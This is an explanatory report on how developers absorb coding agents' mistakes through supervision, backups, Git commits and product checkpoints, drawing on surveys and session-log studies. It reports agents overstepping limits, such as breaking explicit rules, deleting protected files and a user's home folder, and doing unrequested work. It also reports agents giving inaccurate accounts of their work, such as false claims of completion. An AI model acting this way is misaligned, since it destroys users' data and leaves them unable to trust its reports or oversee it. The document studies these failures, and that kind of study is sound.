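# How people change their working habits to absorb the mistakes of AI coding agents

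## Coding agents, their mistakes, and two ways to respond

A coding agent is a program in which a language model decides which tools to use to edit files, run commands and complete a software task. Earlier programming assistants finished the line a developer was typing or answered questions in a chat window. An agent takes a request in ordinary language and works through many steps, using the result of each command to choose the next. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and GitHub Copilot are three of the best known. Some agents run in a code editor and others in a terminal, a text window for typing commands.

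Coding agents act on files and live systems, so their mistakes can do damage that a wrong answer in a chat window can't do by itself. Developers have mostly adapted their habits instead of waiting for better models. They save their work before an agent begins, limit what it can reach, write rules for it, approve some of its actions one at a time and check its code afterwards. Researchers can measure how much each habit catches. It is harder to settle whether the habits are sound engineering or a cover for faults that the makers of the models ought to fix.

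### One small task, from request to release

Suppose an online bicycle parts shop has so many past orders that the page listing them loads slowly. A developer asks an agent to split the list into pages of twenty orders. She also tells it to leave the file old_orders.csv alone because the accountant still needs it.

The shop's code is kept in a repository, which stores a project's files and their history. The history is made up of commits, which are saved states of the tracked files that the developer can recover later. Before the agent starts, she commits her own half-finished work and opens a branch, a separate line of the code where changes don't affect the main one. Protection is easiest to add at this point, because nothing has gone wrong yet. She can also decide which files, commands and credentials the agent gets. A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on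 a system. The agent doesn't need the key to the shop's customer database, for example, to split a list into pages.

The agent then searches for the code that draws the orders page, edits a couple of files and runs the tests. OpenAI described this stage for one version of Codex in an addendum to the system card for its o3 and o4-mini models (the document in which a lab reports a model's risks and the tests it ran). The agent worked in a container, a computing environment isolated from the rest of the machine, which held the user's code and had no internet access after setup. It could read and edit files and run commands, including tests and programs that look for faults in code without running it. While an agent works, the developer can watch and interrupt it if it takes the wrong approach.

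Some steps deserve a closer look before they happen, such as a command that deletes data files the shop's code no longer uses. Many agents can pause at such a point and ask for permission, and the person's decision to let the command run is an action approval. Checking the finished code can't replace this approval. As Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a command can delete data and a file read can expose secrets without leaving any trace in the resulting code.

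When the work is finished, the agent commits its changes to the branch and opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others can review. Automated checks, often called continuous integration or CI, run the tests again. In code review, a colleague reads the changed lines. If the checks pass and the colleague agrees, someone merges the branch into the main code. The new version is then deployed to the servers that customers use. The merge is therefore the last convenient point to stop a bad change from reaching customers, but blocking it can't undo damage the agent has already done outside the branch, such as deleting a file from the developer's laptop.

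### How many developers work this way

In 2025, 31% of respondents to the annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, used AI agents at work. By late April 2026 the share had reached 59%, according to its follow-up survey of 1,100 people, *Agents on a leash* (2026). Most of the growth was in daily use, which rose from 14% to 37%.

Newer figures are higher. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers for *AI Coding Agents* (2026). In May–July 2026, 90% of them used coding agents at work at least weekly, and 68% used them daily. Claude Code was the most common, at 39%, ahead of GitHub Copilot at 21% and Codex at 16%. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), from October, gives a share only for people who use AI, 66% of whom use coding agents.

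Growth over one summer probably explains only part of the gap between 59% and 90%. JetBrains restricted its figures to people who write code in technical jobs, set quotas by region and reweighted the answers. Stack Overflow's April sample included executives and students, and its question covered agents for any kind of work. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow recruits for its annual survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent visitors are more likely to take part. Stack Overflow also reworded that survey's question about AI tools in 2026, which makes the results harder to compare with earlier years. The safe reading is that regular use of coding agents had become normal among professional developers by mid-2026, though the exact share depends on who is surveyed.

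The same surveys suggest that most of these people, by their own account, closely restrict their agents. In April, 60% blocked agents from making system changes without approval, and 63% rarely or never let them run entirely on their own. In October, 67% used AI to generate code in areas they already knew, while only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, which serve real customers. Of the 14,304 people who answered a question on trust in Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, and only 7% trusted it for many tasks including important decisions.

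### Four things that all go by the name of failure

Coding agents fail in different ways, and a habit that catches one kind of failure may be useless against another. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 recorded sessions of real work and sorted the failures they found into categories. Four of these matter most here, and the bicycle shop could run into any of them.

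The most familiar kind of mistake is a coding error, where the agent attempts the right task within the right bounds but writes incorrect code. For example, page two of the orders repeats the last order from page one. In one session from the study, a developer asked for more tests, and the agent wrote one that checked that a function returned 1961 when it actually returned 1936. The test failed as soon as the developer ran it.

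An agent can misread an ambiguous request and still write code that works perfectly. Tang and colleagues recorded a case in which a developer asked "could we paginate?" and the agent built an endless scroll, a list that keeps loading as the user moves down the page. The developer then had to ask how to reach the next page.

A broken explicit rule leaves no such room. The developer wrote that old_orders.csv must stay, and the agent deleted it. In the sessions, agents marked tasks as done although the developer had reserved that for explicit approval, and turned a minimal change to one database column into a whole migration procedure. Broken rules were the most common category in the study, but the boundary of this category is less clear than its name suggests. In one of the study's examples, an agent repeatedly changed the settings of a login service in ways that destroyed user data or threatened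 to. Tang and colleagues label this a broken rule, yet their description says the agent *should have inferred* the rule once the loss was visible. A stricter reader might call the first loss an error and only the repeat a violation.

The last kind of failure is a false report of success, such as when the agent announces that the new orders page works but has never loaded it. In one recorded case, a developer asked for an item-by-item check that a task was complete, and the agent reported that ten out of ten items were in place. The developer's next message was a database error about a missing column. "False" here means inaccurate, because a log can show that a report contradicts the facts but not that the agent intended to deceive. A false report also makes the other failures harder to catch, because it gives the developer a reason to stop looking.

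One event can belong to several categories. An agent that deletes the accountant's file and then lists it as untouched has broken a rule and misreported its work. Tang and colleagues gave more than one label to about three in ten of their episodes. Their categories also included misdiagnosing a technical problem, doing things nobody had requested, and issuing malformed commands.

### Misalignment as an event and as a tendency

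For thinking about working habits, the most useful definition of misalignment is a gap between what an agent does and what its user instructed or intended. Breaking a rule departs from the instruction, and misreading a request departs from the intention. A false report also counts, since hardly any user wants a wrong account of the work. Coding errors are less clear-cut, but they fit the definition because the developer wanted correct code, and Tang and colleagues include them. A narrower definition covers only systems that aim at something other than what the user wants, and excludes those that aim at the right thing but fail. The broad definition fits here because the developer has to deal with the mistake either way, and often can't tell which kind it was.

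Tang and colleagues' measure is also narrower than the broad definition because they counted misalignment only where a developer visibly corrected the agent or pushed back in the conversation. If the shop's developer restores the file by hand without comment, the episode isn't counted. A language model extracted 29,896 candidate episodes from the sessions, and a second pass kept 16,118. In about 39% of the rejected episodes, the first model had flagged conduct to which no developer had visibly objected.

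An episode of this kind happens between one user and one agent. A lasting disposition is a model's tendency to act in a certain way across many users and tasks, and establishing one requires running the model many times and counting. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that the model had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks, though the rates remained low. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) gives the card's rates of destructive behaviour in an internal simulation as 0.019% for GPT-5.6 Sol, one version of the model, and 0.003% for GPT-5.5, roughly a sixfold increase. A developer could work with such a model for months without trouble and then lose a folder, but she couldn't work out the rate from that experience.

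Both senses applied in July 2026, when users reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. The investor Matt Shumer, who had given the agent full access to his computer, lost what he called "almost ALL" of the files on his Mac, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI explained the fault in a statement that the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reproduced. Most of the deletions happened with full access switched on and no sandbox, meaning no barrier between the agent and the rest of the machine. The model tried to point $HOME, the variable programs use to find a user's personal folder, to a temporary directory. It then deleted the personal folder in what Sottiaux called "an honest mistake".

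That describes a slip, but OpenAI had already written in the system card that the model could assume actions were permitted unless the user had explicitly prohibited them, which describes a disposition. Both may be true. A slip with a variable name does harm only when the model is deleting things, and a model that readily takes drastic steps will have more occasions to slip. A handful of reports isn't enough to tell how much each contributed. A clean record can't prove that a tendency is absent either. In a September 2026 revision to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

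### Accommodation and repair

Suppose the agent has deleted old_orders.csv, against the rule. The team can start making nightly backups. The next deletion will then take a few minutes to fix instead of disrupting the accountant's week, but the agent will be just as likely to delete the file as before. This is accommodation, a change in people's habits, rules or systems that reduces the harm of an agent's mistakes without changing the agent. Alternatively, the model's developer can change how the model behaves so that it deletes protected files less often. This is repair, a change to the model or the agent product that makes the mistake rarer.

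OpenAI has tried to fix a very similar fault. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, it wrote that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made while the agent was working. So during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, OpenAI added a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and it rewarded the model for completing the task without undoing them. It also changed the product's built-in instructions so that the agent would raise a conflict with the user before going on. The score on OpenAI's test of avoiding destructive actions rose from 0.76 for the previous model to 0.88, according to figures reproduced by OwnYourAI, which is a clear gain but still some distance short of 1. A later model, GPT-5.6, still deleted people's files.

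A change can be accommodation even when the vendor makes it. The Decoder reported that after the July deletions, OpenAI updated its documentation, steered users toward safer permission modes and added safeguards. Steering users toward safer settings is accommodation because the model stays the same. A safeguard inside the product that blocks a deletion falls between the two kinds of response, because fewer files are lost but the model may attempt deletions as often as before.

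The shop can both set up backups and report the deletion to the model's developer. It would want backups even without an agent, since people delete files too. But once the backups work, the report is easier to skip, so some accommodations can end up hiding the fault they guard against.

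## Watching agents at work and correcting them

Backups help after an agent has made a mistake, but developers also try to catch mistakes earlier by watching what the agent does and correcting it. This takes no preparation and works with any agent. When Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026, 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed.

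How much a developer catches by watching an agent depends on what she can recognise. *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (2025), an essay by a programmer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes several months of work with agents built into code editors. The programmer wrote of the sessions that went well, "I intervened, corrected and steered all the time." In one case, a build failed because it copied in code libraries made for a different type of processor, but the agent blamed the processor setting and changed it. The programmer had met this problem many times and quickly redirected the agent, whereas a beginner might well have accepted the agent's diagnosis.

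### The seven stages of supervision

*The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) examines how developers organise this work. The researchers observed 19 developers with at least three years' experience. Each brought a task from a real project and worked on it with an agent for about 40 minutes while thinking aloud, then drew a diagram of how they supervise. The researchers compared the results with Sheridan's older framework for how people oversee autopilots and industrial robots, which has five stages: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. They identified seven stages for coding agents, which the developer at the bicycle shop might go through as follows.

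- **Plan.** She writes down that the orders page needs pages of twenty, that old_orders.csv must stay, and what counts as finished. An operator of an older machine had to translate the plan into commands, but here the plan is already the agent's first instruction. She may revise it several times, often with the agent's help, before handing it over.
- **Monitor.** While the agent works, she reads its reasoning and follows its commands and edits. She can add a prompt without stopping it. If she sees a fundamental problem, she stops the run and goes back to planning.
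- **Wait.** She leaves the agent running and does something else. One participant used this time to plan the next task, and another sometimes watched YouTube. Developers switch between monitoring and waiting during the same run.
- **Review.** Once the agent has finished, she reads the changes, runs the tests and tries out the page, often in several rounds. One participant was looking for the gap between what he had meant and what he got, because no plan captures everything.
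- **Teach.** If something is wrong, she can explain it in a new prompt. The agent starts again, and she returns to monitoring or waiting and then to review.
- **Manual fix.** She can also correct the code herself, which leads straight back to review. Participants did this when the change was small or when they expected more prompting to be a waste of time.
- **Update assets.** Sometimes she records a lesson in an instruction file or the project's documentation, where it can guide the next plan. This stage is optional.

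The scheme is descriptive, and Park and colleagues didn't test whether any way of dividing effort between the stages catches more mistakes. They also explained Sheridan's framework to the participants before the drawing began, which may have influenced the diagrams. Still, the scheme highlights that developers often aren't watching the agent work. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *From Watching to Steering*, which draws on interviews with 12 experienced users. Most checked the work after the agent had finished, while others followed along when a task was ambiguous or risky.

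Whether watching is practical depends on how long the agent runs. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, half of the agent's turns lasted no more than about 20 seconds and nine in ten ended within a minute and a half, which is short enough for anyone to watch. But one turn in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or longer, and a developer who starts such a run will probably do something else in the meantime. The number of steps can also make an agent hard to follow. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues) analysed 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions from June 2026 and found few user prompts, each setting off a long series of steps. There were 761 million calls to language models, or nearly 60 per session.

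### What makes developers step in

More developers report stepping in because the agent was heading the wrong way than because it was about to do something dangerous. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% had stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was going in the wrong direction, 54% because its approach was wrong or overcomplicated, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked for. Fewer had done so because the agent was about to modify a file it shouldn't touch (35%) or because of a risky or destructive command (34%). These percentages don't show how often each reason came up.

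An agent could prevent some of these interventions by asking first. In the same survey, 57% of respondents wanted the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Among those who had stepped in because the agent misunderstood a task, 66% wanted this, compared with 40% of the others. But Claude Code stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of the turns that Baumann and colleagues analysed, so users usually have to notice misunderstandings themselves.

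Users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns. One user asked for a change to a README file, the text that introduces a project, but the agent began running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. Many interruptions come just after the agent finishes its plan and before it starts coding. That step made up 0.1% of all the agents' actions but was the last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns. It is a good time to object because there are no edits to undo yet.

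People seem to change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, a February 2026 study by Anthropic found that experienced users approved fewer steps individually but interrupted more often. The Decoder's report on the same study described the increase as small.

Users who notice an agent's mistake often have only crude ways to correct it. The users Yan and colleagues interviewed could either let the agent continue, and risk it building on the mistake, or restart it and lose the good work too. They wanted to go back to the step where things went wrong. The researchers built VibeTrace, a tool that shows an agent's run as a series of steps and lets the user branch off from any of them with a correction. The interviewees also distrusted the agents' summaries, which described actions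 without evidence that the agents had taken them.

### What developers object to

Tang and colleagues published the most detailed account of these objections in May 2026. They combined 14,789 sessions saved with SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories, with 5,785 sessions from the first release of SWE-chat. The sessions came from 1,639 repositories and ran from September 2024 to April 2026. Some took place in a code editor and others in a terminal.

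GPT-5.4, the language model that picked out the episodes, read each session as a whole, since an objection in the eighth message may only make sense alongside an instruction in the third. It had to quote supporting messages for every episode. Two experts checked 200 of the 16,118 episodes that remained after the second pass and judged 93% to be genuine. They also rated how completely the method had captured the episodes in 30 sessions, averaging 1.77 out of 2. When Tang and colleagues repeated the process on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, it found 362 episodes, compared with GPT-5.4's 340, and the distribution of failure types was similar.

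The episodes fell into seven forms. The percentages add up to more than 100 because an episode could have more than one label.

| Form of misalignment | All episodes | In editors | On the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a developer's explicit constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misreading what the developer meant | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Reporting its own work inaccurately | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
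| Writing faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnosing the technical problem | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Doing more than the developer asked | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Issuing malformed commands | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

Clearer instructions would help with some of these forms more than others. In 44.10% of the misreadings, the developer had left an important gap in the request. Broken constraints are harder to blame on the wording, since Tang and colleagues attribute 73.68% of them to the agent failing to follow an instruction it had clearly received. In a smaller group, the agent followed its default behavior instead of a stated preference, for example by adding checks for already valid data when the developer had asked for minimal code.

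Agents often misdiagnosed problems because they acted too soon. In one session, the developer pasted in error messages that named particular files. The agent replied that those files didn't exist in the project and blamed an outdated configuration, but the next build failed on the same files. When agents did too much, it was sometimes because they had mistaken a question for an instruction. One developer asked why the second slide of a presentation was in landscape format, and the agent changed the format of the whole presentation, although the developer had wanted landscape. In both cases, the developer objected quickly because the mistake was visible in the next result.

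Inaccurate reports are a bigger problem for developers who rely on watching the agent. A developer who is waiting or running several agents is likely to read the closing message first. In 27.56% of the episodes with a false report, the agent had also broken a constraint. Typically, it claimed to have met a condition the developer had set when it visibly hadn't. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of respondents often saw agents claim to be finished when parts of the work were missing or broken.

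### Editors and the command line

Developers objected more often in editors than on the command line. Tang and colleagues found 13.2 episodes per 100 user messages in editors, compared with about 5 on the command line. Faulty code accounted for a much larger share of the episodes in editors, while almost half of those on the command line involved a broken constraint.

The damage also spread further on the command line. Of the command-line episodes that harmed a system, 31.03% affected the state of the project, such as its version history or live website, compared with 12.70% of those in editors. Another 7.82% reached external systems, compared with 1.60% in editors. Command-line agents often deploy software and call outside services, so their mistakes can do damage in more places.

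The two groups used different agents for different tasks, and people tend to hand over larger jobs on the command line, so the comparison doesn't show that moving an agent from the terminal to an editor makes it safer. When Tang and colleagues compared editor and command-line sessions within the SpecStory data alone, the differences were in the same direction, but the gap in broken constraints shrank to 44.75% against 32.26%.

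### What the mistakes cost

In 90.50% of the episodes, the mistake only wasted the developer's effort or reduced her trust in the agent. She had to explain the request again or check a claim, but nothing in the project or its systems broke. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, mostly to the code. Eleven episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse. For example, agents published a release without confirmation, or rewrote a repository's history and deleted uncommitted work.

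The 90.50% figure is rough because severity was the hardest thing to label. GPT-5.4's severity labels matched the experts' in only 64 of 100 test cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 distinguished wasted effort from easily reversed damage differently than GPT-5.4 did. The finding that serious damage is rare is more reliable, since both models labelled fewer than 2% of cases as hard to reverse.

The figure also doesn't mean that the agents would have been harmless if left alone, since the study only counted episodes in which a developer was present and objected. Tang and colleagues argue that developers dealt with the mistakes before they could spread into the project. That is plausible, but the logs don't include similar, unwatched agents for comparison.

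In the study, only 1,504 episodes (9.33%) had a visible resolution, partly because developers usually move on to their next request without saying that a correction worked. The agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91.49% of these episodes, the developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%. The method practically guarantees a low figure for self-correction, because it relies on developers' objections and so misses errors that agents repair before anyone complains. The 2.99% is therefore not proof that agents almost never fix their own mistakes.

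Agents corrected their own mistakes more often when the computer gave them immediate feedback. In the resolved episodes with malformed commands, they made about a fifth of the corrections themselves, since a malformed command normally produces an error message. A misread request produces none, so the developer has to point out the mistake.

### Fewer objections, but more of them about rules and reports

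Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, with a trend of about 2.6 fewer episodes per 100 messages every 100 days. Some of this decline may come from a change in the sample, because command-line sessions had a lower rate throughout and were concentrated in the later months. The decline alone doesn't show how the models changed.

The mix of complaints also changed. Faulty code, misdiagnoses and unrequested work shrank as a share of all episodes, while broken constraints and inaccurate reports grew. Because the total fell, a larger share doesn't necessarily mean that agents broke more rules than before. The share of broken constraints rose significantly both in editors and on the command line. The rise in inaccurate reports was significant only when Tang and colleagues combined the two settings, so it may partly reflect the growing number of command-line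 sessions, where such reports were already more common.

Tang and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that training caused the shift. Tests can score code automatically, but it is harder to score whether an agent respected a developer's wishes or described its work honestly. If they are right, developers who watch their agents will spend less of their time spotting bugs and more of it checking whether the agent did as it was told.

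The study misses mistakes that developers fix without comment, which skews the share of each type of mistake. People complain when an agent ignores an instruction, but many will just fix a small bug in the editor. Faulty code is probably more common, relative to broken constraints, than the table suggests. The sample also leaves out private company projects, because it consists of logs that developers chose to make public.

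### Pushback in half of all turns

The newer version of SWE-chat, by Baumann and colleagues, gives a much higher figure for objections. Users of Claude Code pushed back after 45.7% of prompts, or 50.2% with interruptions included. This combined share stayed roughly stable from January to September 2026 and was about the same whether the agent wrote nearly all the code or none of it.

Baumann and colleagues found pushback in about half of all turns, while Tang and colleagues found only 5 episodes per 100 messages on the command line, even though the two datasets overlap. Most of the difference comes from what they counted. Tang and colleagues grouped a whole dispute into one episode and kept it only if the quoted messages supported it. Baumann and colleagues labelled each prompt separately, so a dispute that took four messages to settle could count four times. They also counted changes of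 mind as pushback, such as "On second thought, skip the tests", although the agent may have done nothing wrong. The small language model that applied the labels agreed with human judges 79% of the time on whether a prompt was pushback at all. The 45.7% is best understood as a measure of how much people steer agents, not as an error rate.

Much of that steering is routine. Baumann and colleagues had a model rate the success of each session from 0 to 100, and 87.5% scored at least 50 despite the pushback. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) found that in most interventions, developers asked Copilot for fairly small changes. In some pull requests, though, developers went through four to nine rounds and practically led the agent through the requirements, and some made the remaining changes themselves.

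Developers also correct agents by deleting their code, which requires no message to the agent. Of all the lines agents wrote in SWE-chat, 59.4% survived into a commit. Developers deleted about 30%, and the agent or the developer rewrote most of the rest. Deleted code seldom came back in another form. In a check of 100 deletions, 92 left no trace in the commit. The true survival rate may be lower, because the dataset excludes sessions whose output the developer abandoned entirely.

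The figure was 44.3% in the April 2026 release, so it has risen a good deal. Agents may have become better at writing code that people want to keep. But the dataset also grew from 205 repositories to 707, and the share of sessions with Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%, so the two figures come from rather different samples. Survival also isn't the same as quality. Where agents wrote practically all of the committed code, developers kept 65.0% of the lines, and Baumann and colleagues point out that this could mean better code or less careful checking.

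Corrections also tend not to last. Tang and colleagues found misalignment in 51.9% of sessions that followed a session with misalignment in the same repository, compared with 33.6% of those that followed a session without it. Difficult projects and demanding users would explain some of that difference. But the people Yan and colleagues interviewed also said they kept making the same corrections, because they rarely wrote them down where the agent would find them later. Correcting the agent is accommodation in its simplest form. It changes what the agent does in the current session but not the model, so the developer has to do it again each time.

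### Less work, but tiring work

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said that agents had reduced their workload, and 72% said tasks took less mental effort. Yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents reported both a reduced workload and at least five activities this demanding.

There is no real contradiction here. An agent can take over hours of typing and leave behind a shorter stretch of harder work. The activities that people most often found demanding all involved checking something they hadn't made themselves:

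- understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written (59%)
- keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents (58%)
- dealing with uncertainty about whether the output was correct and complete (57%)

Tired supervisors may also let more mistakes through. Half of the respondents said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks were somewhat more likely to say this, with a correlation of 0.24 (1 would be a perfect match). They were also more likely to say that agents had made their work less satisfying. Both links are modest, and a one-time survey can't show which came first. The demands of monitoring could lead people to approve code they don't understand, or people who already feel the work is beyond them could find everything more demanding.

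Guiding and correcting an agent sometimes takes as much effort as the agent saves. In the survey, 38% said they did a task themselves when guiding and correcting the agent would take more work than the task. One respondent spent more time "explaining the codebase and correcting assumptions" than the agent seemed to save. In the Reddit discussions that Park and colleagues analysed, some developers had responded by putting more effort into the plan so that they could leave the agent alone for longer. Others had a second agent check the first. These strategies move the work to another stage or another program, and the study didn't measure whether they reduce the total.

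Watching an agent works best for people who can recognise when it is going wrong, and working with AI may make that skill harder to acquire. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes an experiment by Anthropic in which software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. The group with AI help scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards, and the gap was widest on questions about debugging. Participants who asked the AI questions generally did better than those who only had it write code.

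### Whether supervision makes the working day longer

Some evidence suggests that developers who use AI work longer hours, but none of it shows that supervising agents is the cause. Multitudes, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams, studied more than 500 developers in late 2025. According to Scientific American, the developers merged 27.2% more pull requests and made 19.6% more commits outside their normal hours after their teams adopted AI. Multitudes didn't establish that AI caused either change, though its founder said that people in interviews felt pressure to get more done.

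The rise in out-of-hours commits is weaker evidence of overwork than it looks, because a commit records when someone saved work, not how long they worked. If developers produce more at all hours, they will also produce more in the evening. Merged pull requests rose faster than out-of-hours commits, so evening work may not have grown as a share of the total.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied working life more directly, but only at one American technology company. After adopting AI, employees took on more tasks, worked faster and put in more hours. Some began prompting the AI during lunch and other breaks, although the company hadn't required anyone to use it. Their longer days came at least partly from extra work they chose to take on, rather than from having to clean up after an agent.

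Time spent with an agent isn't necessarily extra time either. Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code now spend an average of 20 hours a week in it, but much of that presumably replaces time they used to spend writing code by hand. To measure how much time supervision adds, researchers would have to record how long developers spend monitoring, reviewing and correcting agents, and compare their whole working week with that of similar developers who don't use agents. Neither Multitudes nor the Berkeley researchers measured supervision time separately.

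## Saving work before the agent can damage it

An agent can edit five files in the time a developer takes to read one, so even an attentive developer will miss some mistakes. To have a saved version to return to, developers usually make a commit in Git, which most teams use to record a repository's history, before giving the agent a task and another after every result worth keeping.

Programmers who write about working with agents often recommend saving work before the agent can damage it. The Google engineer Osmani (2026), in *My LLM coding workflow going into 2026*, compares commits to save points in a game and makes one after each small task. The blogger hamy (2025), in *How to Checkpoint Code Projects with AI Agents*, commits only after reviewing and adjusting the agent's code. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, studied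 the writings of four prominent early adopters and found that they prepared for agents partly by setting up recovery through version control.

It is unclear how common this habit is. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), researchers observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed another 99. Two people in each group mentioned using version control to make rollbacks easier. Those counts could be low, because many developers may commit so routinely that they wouldn't think to mention it. The case for the habit therefore rests on practitioners' advice and on what Git is known to do.

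### Keeping three files out of five

The blogger kjetiljd breaks the habit into four steps. For the developer at the bicycle shop, who wants her orders in pages of twenty, they might go like this:

1. She runs `git add -A` and then `git commit -m "before pagination"`. Git now has a recoverable copy of the project as it stands.
2. She lets the agent work. It edits the orders page, the database query behind it, the tests, the site's stylesheet and a function that formats dates across the whole site.
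3. She runs `git diff` to see the changed lines. The first three files contain what she asked for. In the stylesheet, though, the agent has recoloured every button, and the date function now puts the month before the day.
4. She runs `git restore style.css dates.py`, which returns those two files to the commit, and leaves the other three alone.

She should rerun the tests before committing again, because the files she kept may depend on the ones she restored. She also needs `git status` in step 3, since `git diff` leaves out new files. If the agent has already committed its work, `git diff` prints nothing, so she has to name her earlier commit in the command to compare the files with it.

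The habit only helps with mistakes she notices. If she overlooks the fault in the date function, her next commit will include it, and so will the code she restores from that commit.

She could instead ask the agent to reverse the two changes, but going back to a clean state may work better than patching a bad one. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 82 long engineering tasks. Some agents had to keep working from whatever state they had reached. Others could return their files and conversation to an earlier point and keep a note about what had gone wrong. The agents that could rewind had the highest success rate with both models in the comparison, and those that had to carry on stopped improving earliest. The agents decided when to rewind, so this is only indirect evidence that it helps when a developer does it by hand.

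### When the developer's own edits are mixed in

Suppose the developer is halfway through rewriting the date function and skips the first commit. The agent then edits the same file. The diff shows her changes and the agent's without distinguishing them, and `git restore dates.py` deletes both. Git can't recover her version because it never stored a copy.

A product's built-in undo can cause the same loss. According to *Checkpoints and rewind*, in the documentation for Amazon's coding agent Kiro, developers who edit a file by hand after the agent has saved a snapshot of it will lose those edits if they go back to the snapshot. Sharing a file with an agent can be unpleasant even without a rollback. One developer observed for *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* remarked, "well, that's not nice", when he found that the agent had changed a file he was in the middle of editing.

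Some tools keep the developer's edits separate from the agent's. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes an assistant that copies the user's uncommitted changes into a separate folder and commits them there as a baseline. When the agent finishes, the assistant merges back only the changes made after that baseline. Junie, JetBrains' coding agent, lets the user choose whether to move uncommitted changes into a new working folder or start clean. With plain Git, the developer can set her edits aside with `git stash`, but the agent then works without them, and they may conflict with its changes when she restores them.

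### Small commits, branches and working trees

Small commits make it easier to find and remove a mistake. Osmani notes that if an agent makes five changes and something breaks, separate commits help show which change was responsible. kjetiljd finds it hard to get agents to commit in such small steps, so for now this is mostly the developer's job.

A branch keeps the agent's commits out of the main code, but a project folder can hold only one branch's files at a time. Two agents in the same folder will overwrite each other's edits. Developers who run several agents therefore give each one a Git worktree, an extra folder with its own files and branch that shares the repository's history. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) presents worktrees as the basis of parallel work with agents, but warns that they separate code and not running programs. If both agents use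 the same test database and one empties it, the other's tests will fail.

Claude Code can create worktrees itself, but Anthropic documents some behavior that could surprise a developer who has just made a careful commit. By default, a new worktree starts from the main branch on the remote server, so it lacks any commits she hasn't pushed there. It also lacks files that Git ignores, such as `.env`, which often contains passwords, unless she lists them for copying. Claude Code blocks its editing tools from changing files in the original folder, but it doesn't track which files a shell command writes, so a copy command can still overwrite something there. Removing a worktree deletes all the work in it, though Claude Code requires confirmation in interactive sessions if there is anything to lose.

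### What automatic checkpoints restore

Many products also save checkpoints automatically. Claude Code makes one at every prompt, keeps file snapshots for the latest 100 checkpoints in a session, and deletes them after about 30 days by default. Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* describes a similar feature in the code editor VS Code, and Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes one in a service for building apps in the browser. The agent in Docker's *Snapshots* stores its copies in a hidden Git repository separate from the project's own. Cursor, another code editor, also has checkpoints, which work as before in its 2026 version, according to a reply in the forum thread *Cursor 3*.

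| Product | What a checkpoint can restore | What stays as it is |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code | Files changed with its editing tools, the conversation, or both | Files changed by shell commands; most edits by helper agents |
| Microsoft's VS Code | Affected project files and chat history | Effects of terminal commands, network requests and deployments; external services |
| Kiro | Files changed with its built-in editing tools, and the conversation | Files changed by shell commands or connected outside tools |
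| Cursor | The agent's changes to the code | The developer's manual edits |
| Replit | Project files, settings and conversation; the development database if the user selects it | The production database |
| Docker's agent | Files in the working folder | Anything that isn't a file on disk |

The gap around shell commands matters most because agents run them all the time. If Claude Code deletes old_orders.csv with `rm`, rewinding won't restore the file. Docker's agent records the state of the whole folder instead of individual edits, so it has a better chance of recovering such a file.

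Replit promises users that they "never have to worry about losing" their work, but by default a rollback doesn't restore the database, so the code and database can end up in states that no longer match. If the agent renamed a database column and updated the code to use the new name, rolling back only the code would leave it referring to a column that no longer exists.

Checkpoints can also fail. In the Cursor forum thread *Chat Checkpoints don't revert code properly*, a user reported that restoring one had not worked. The reply confirmed a known bug where the chat reverts but the files stay modified, and suggested making a Git commit before big agent sessions. Anthropic and Cursor also advise users to keep using Git alongside their checkpoints.

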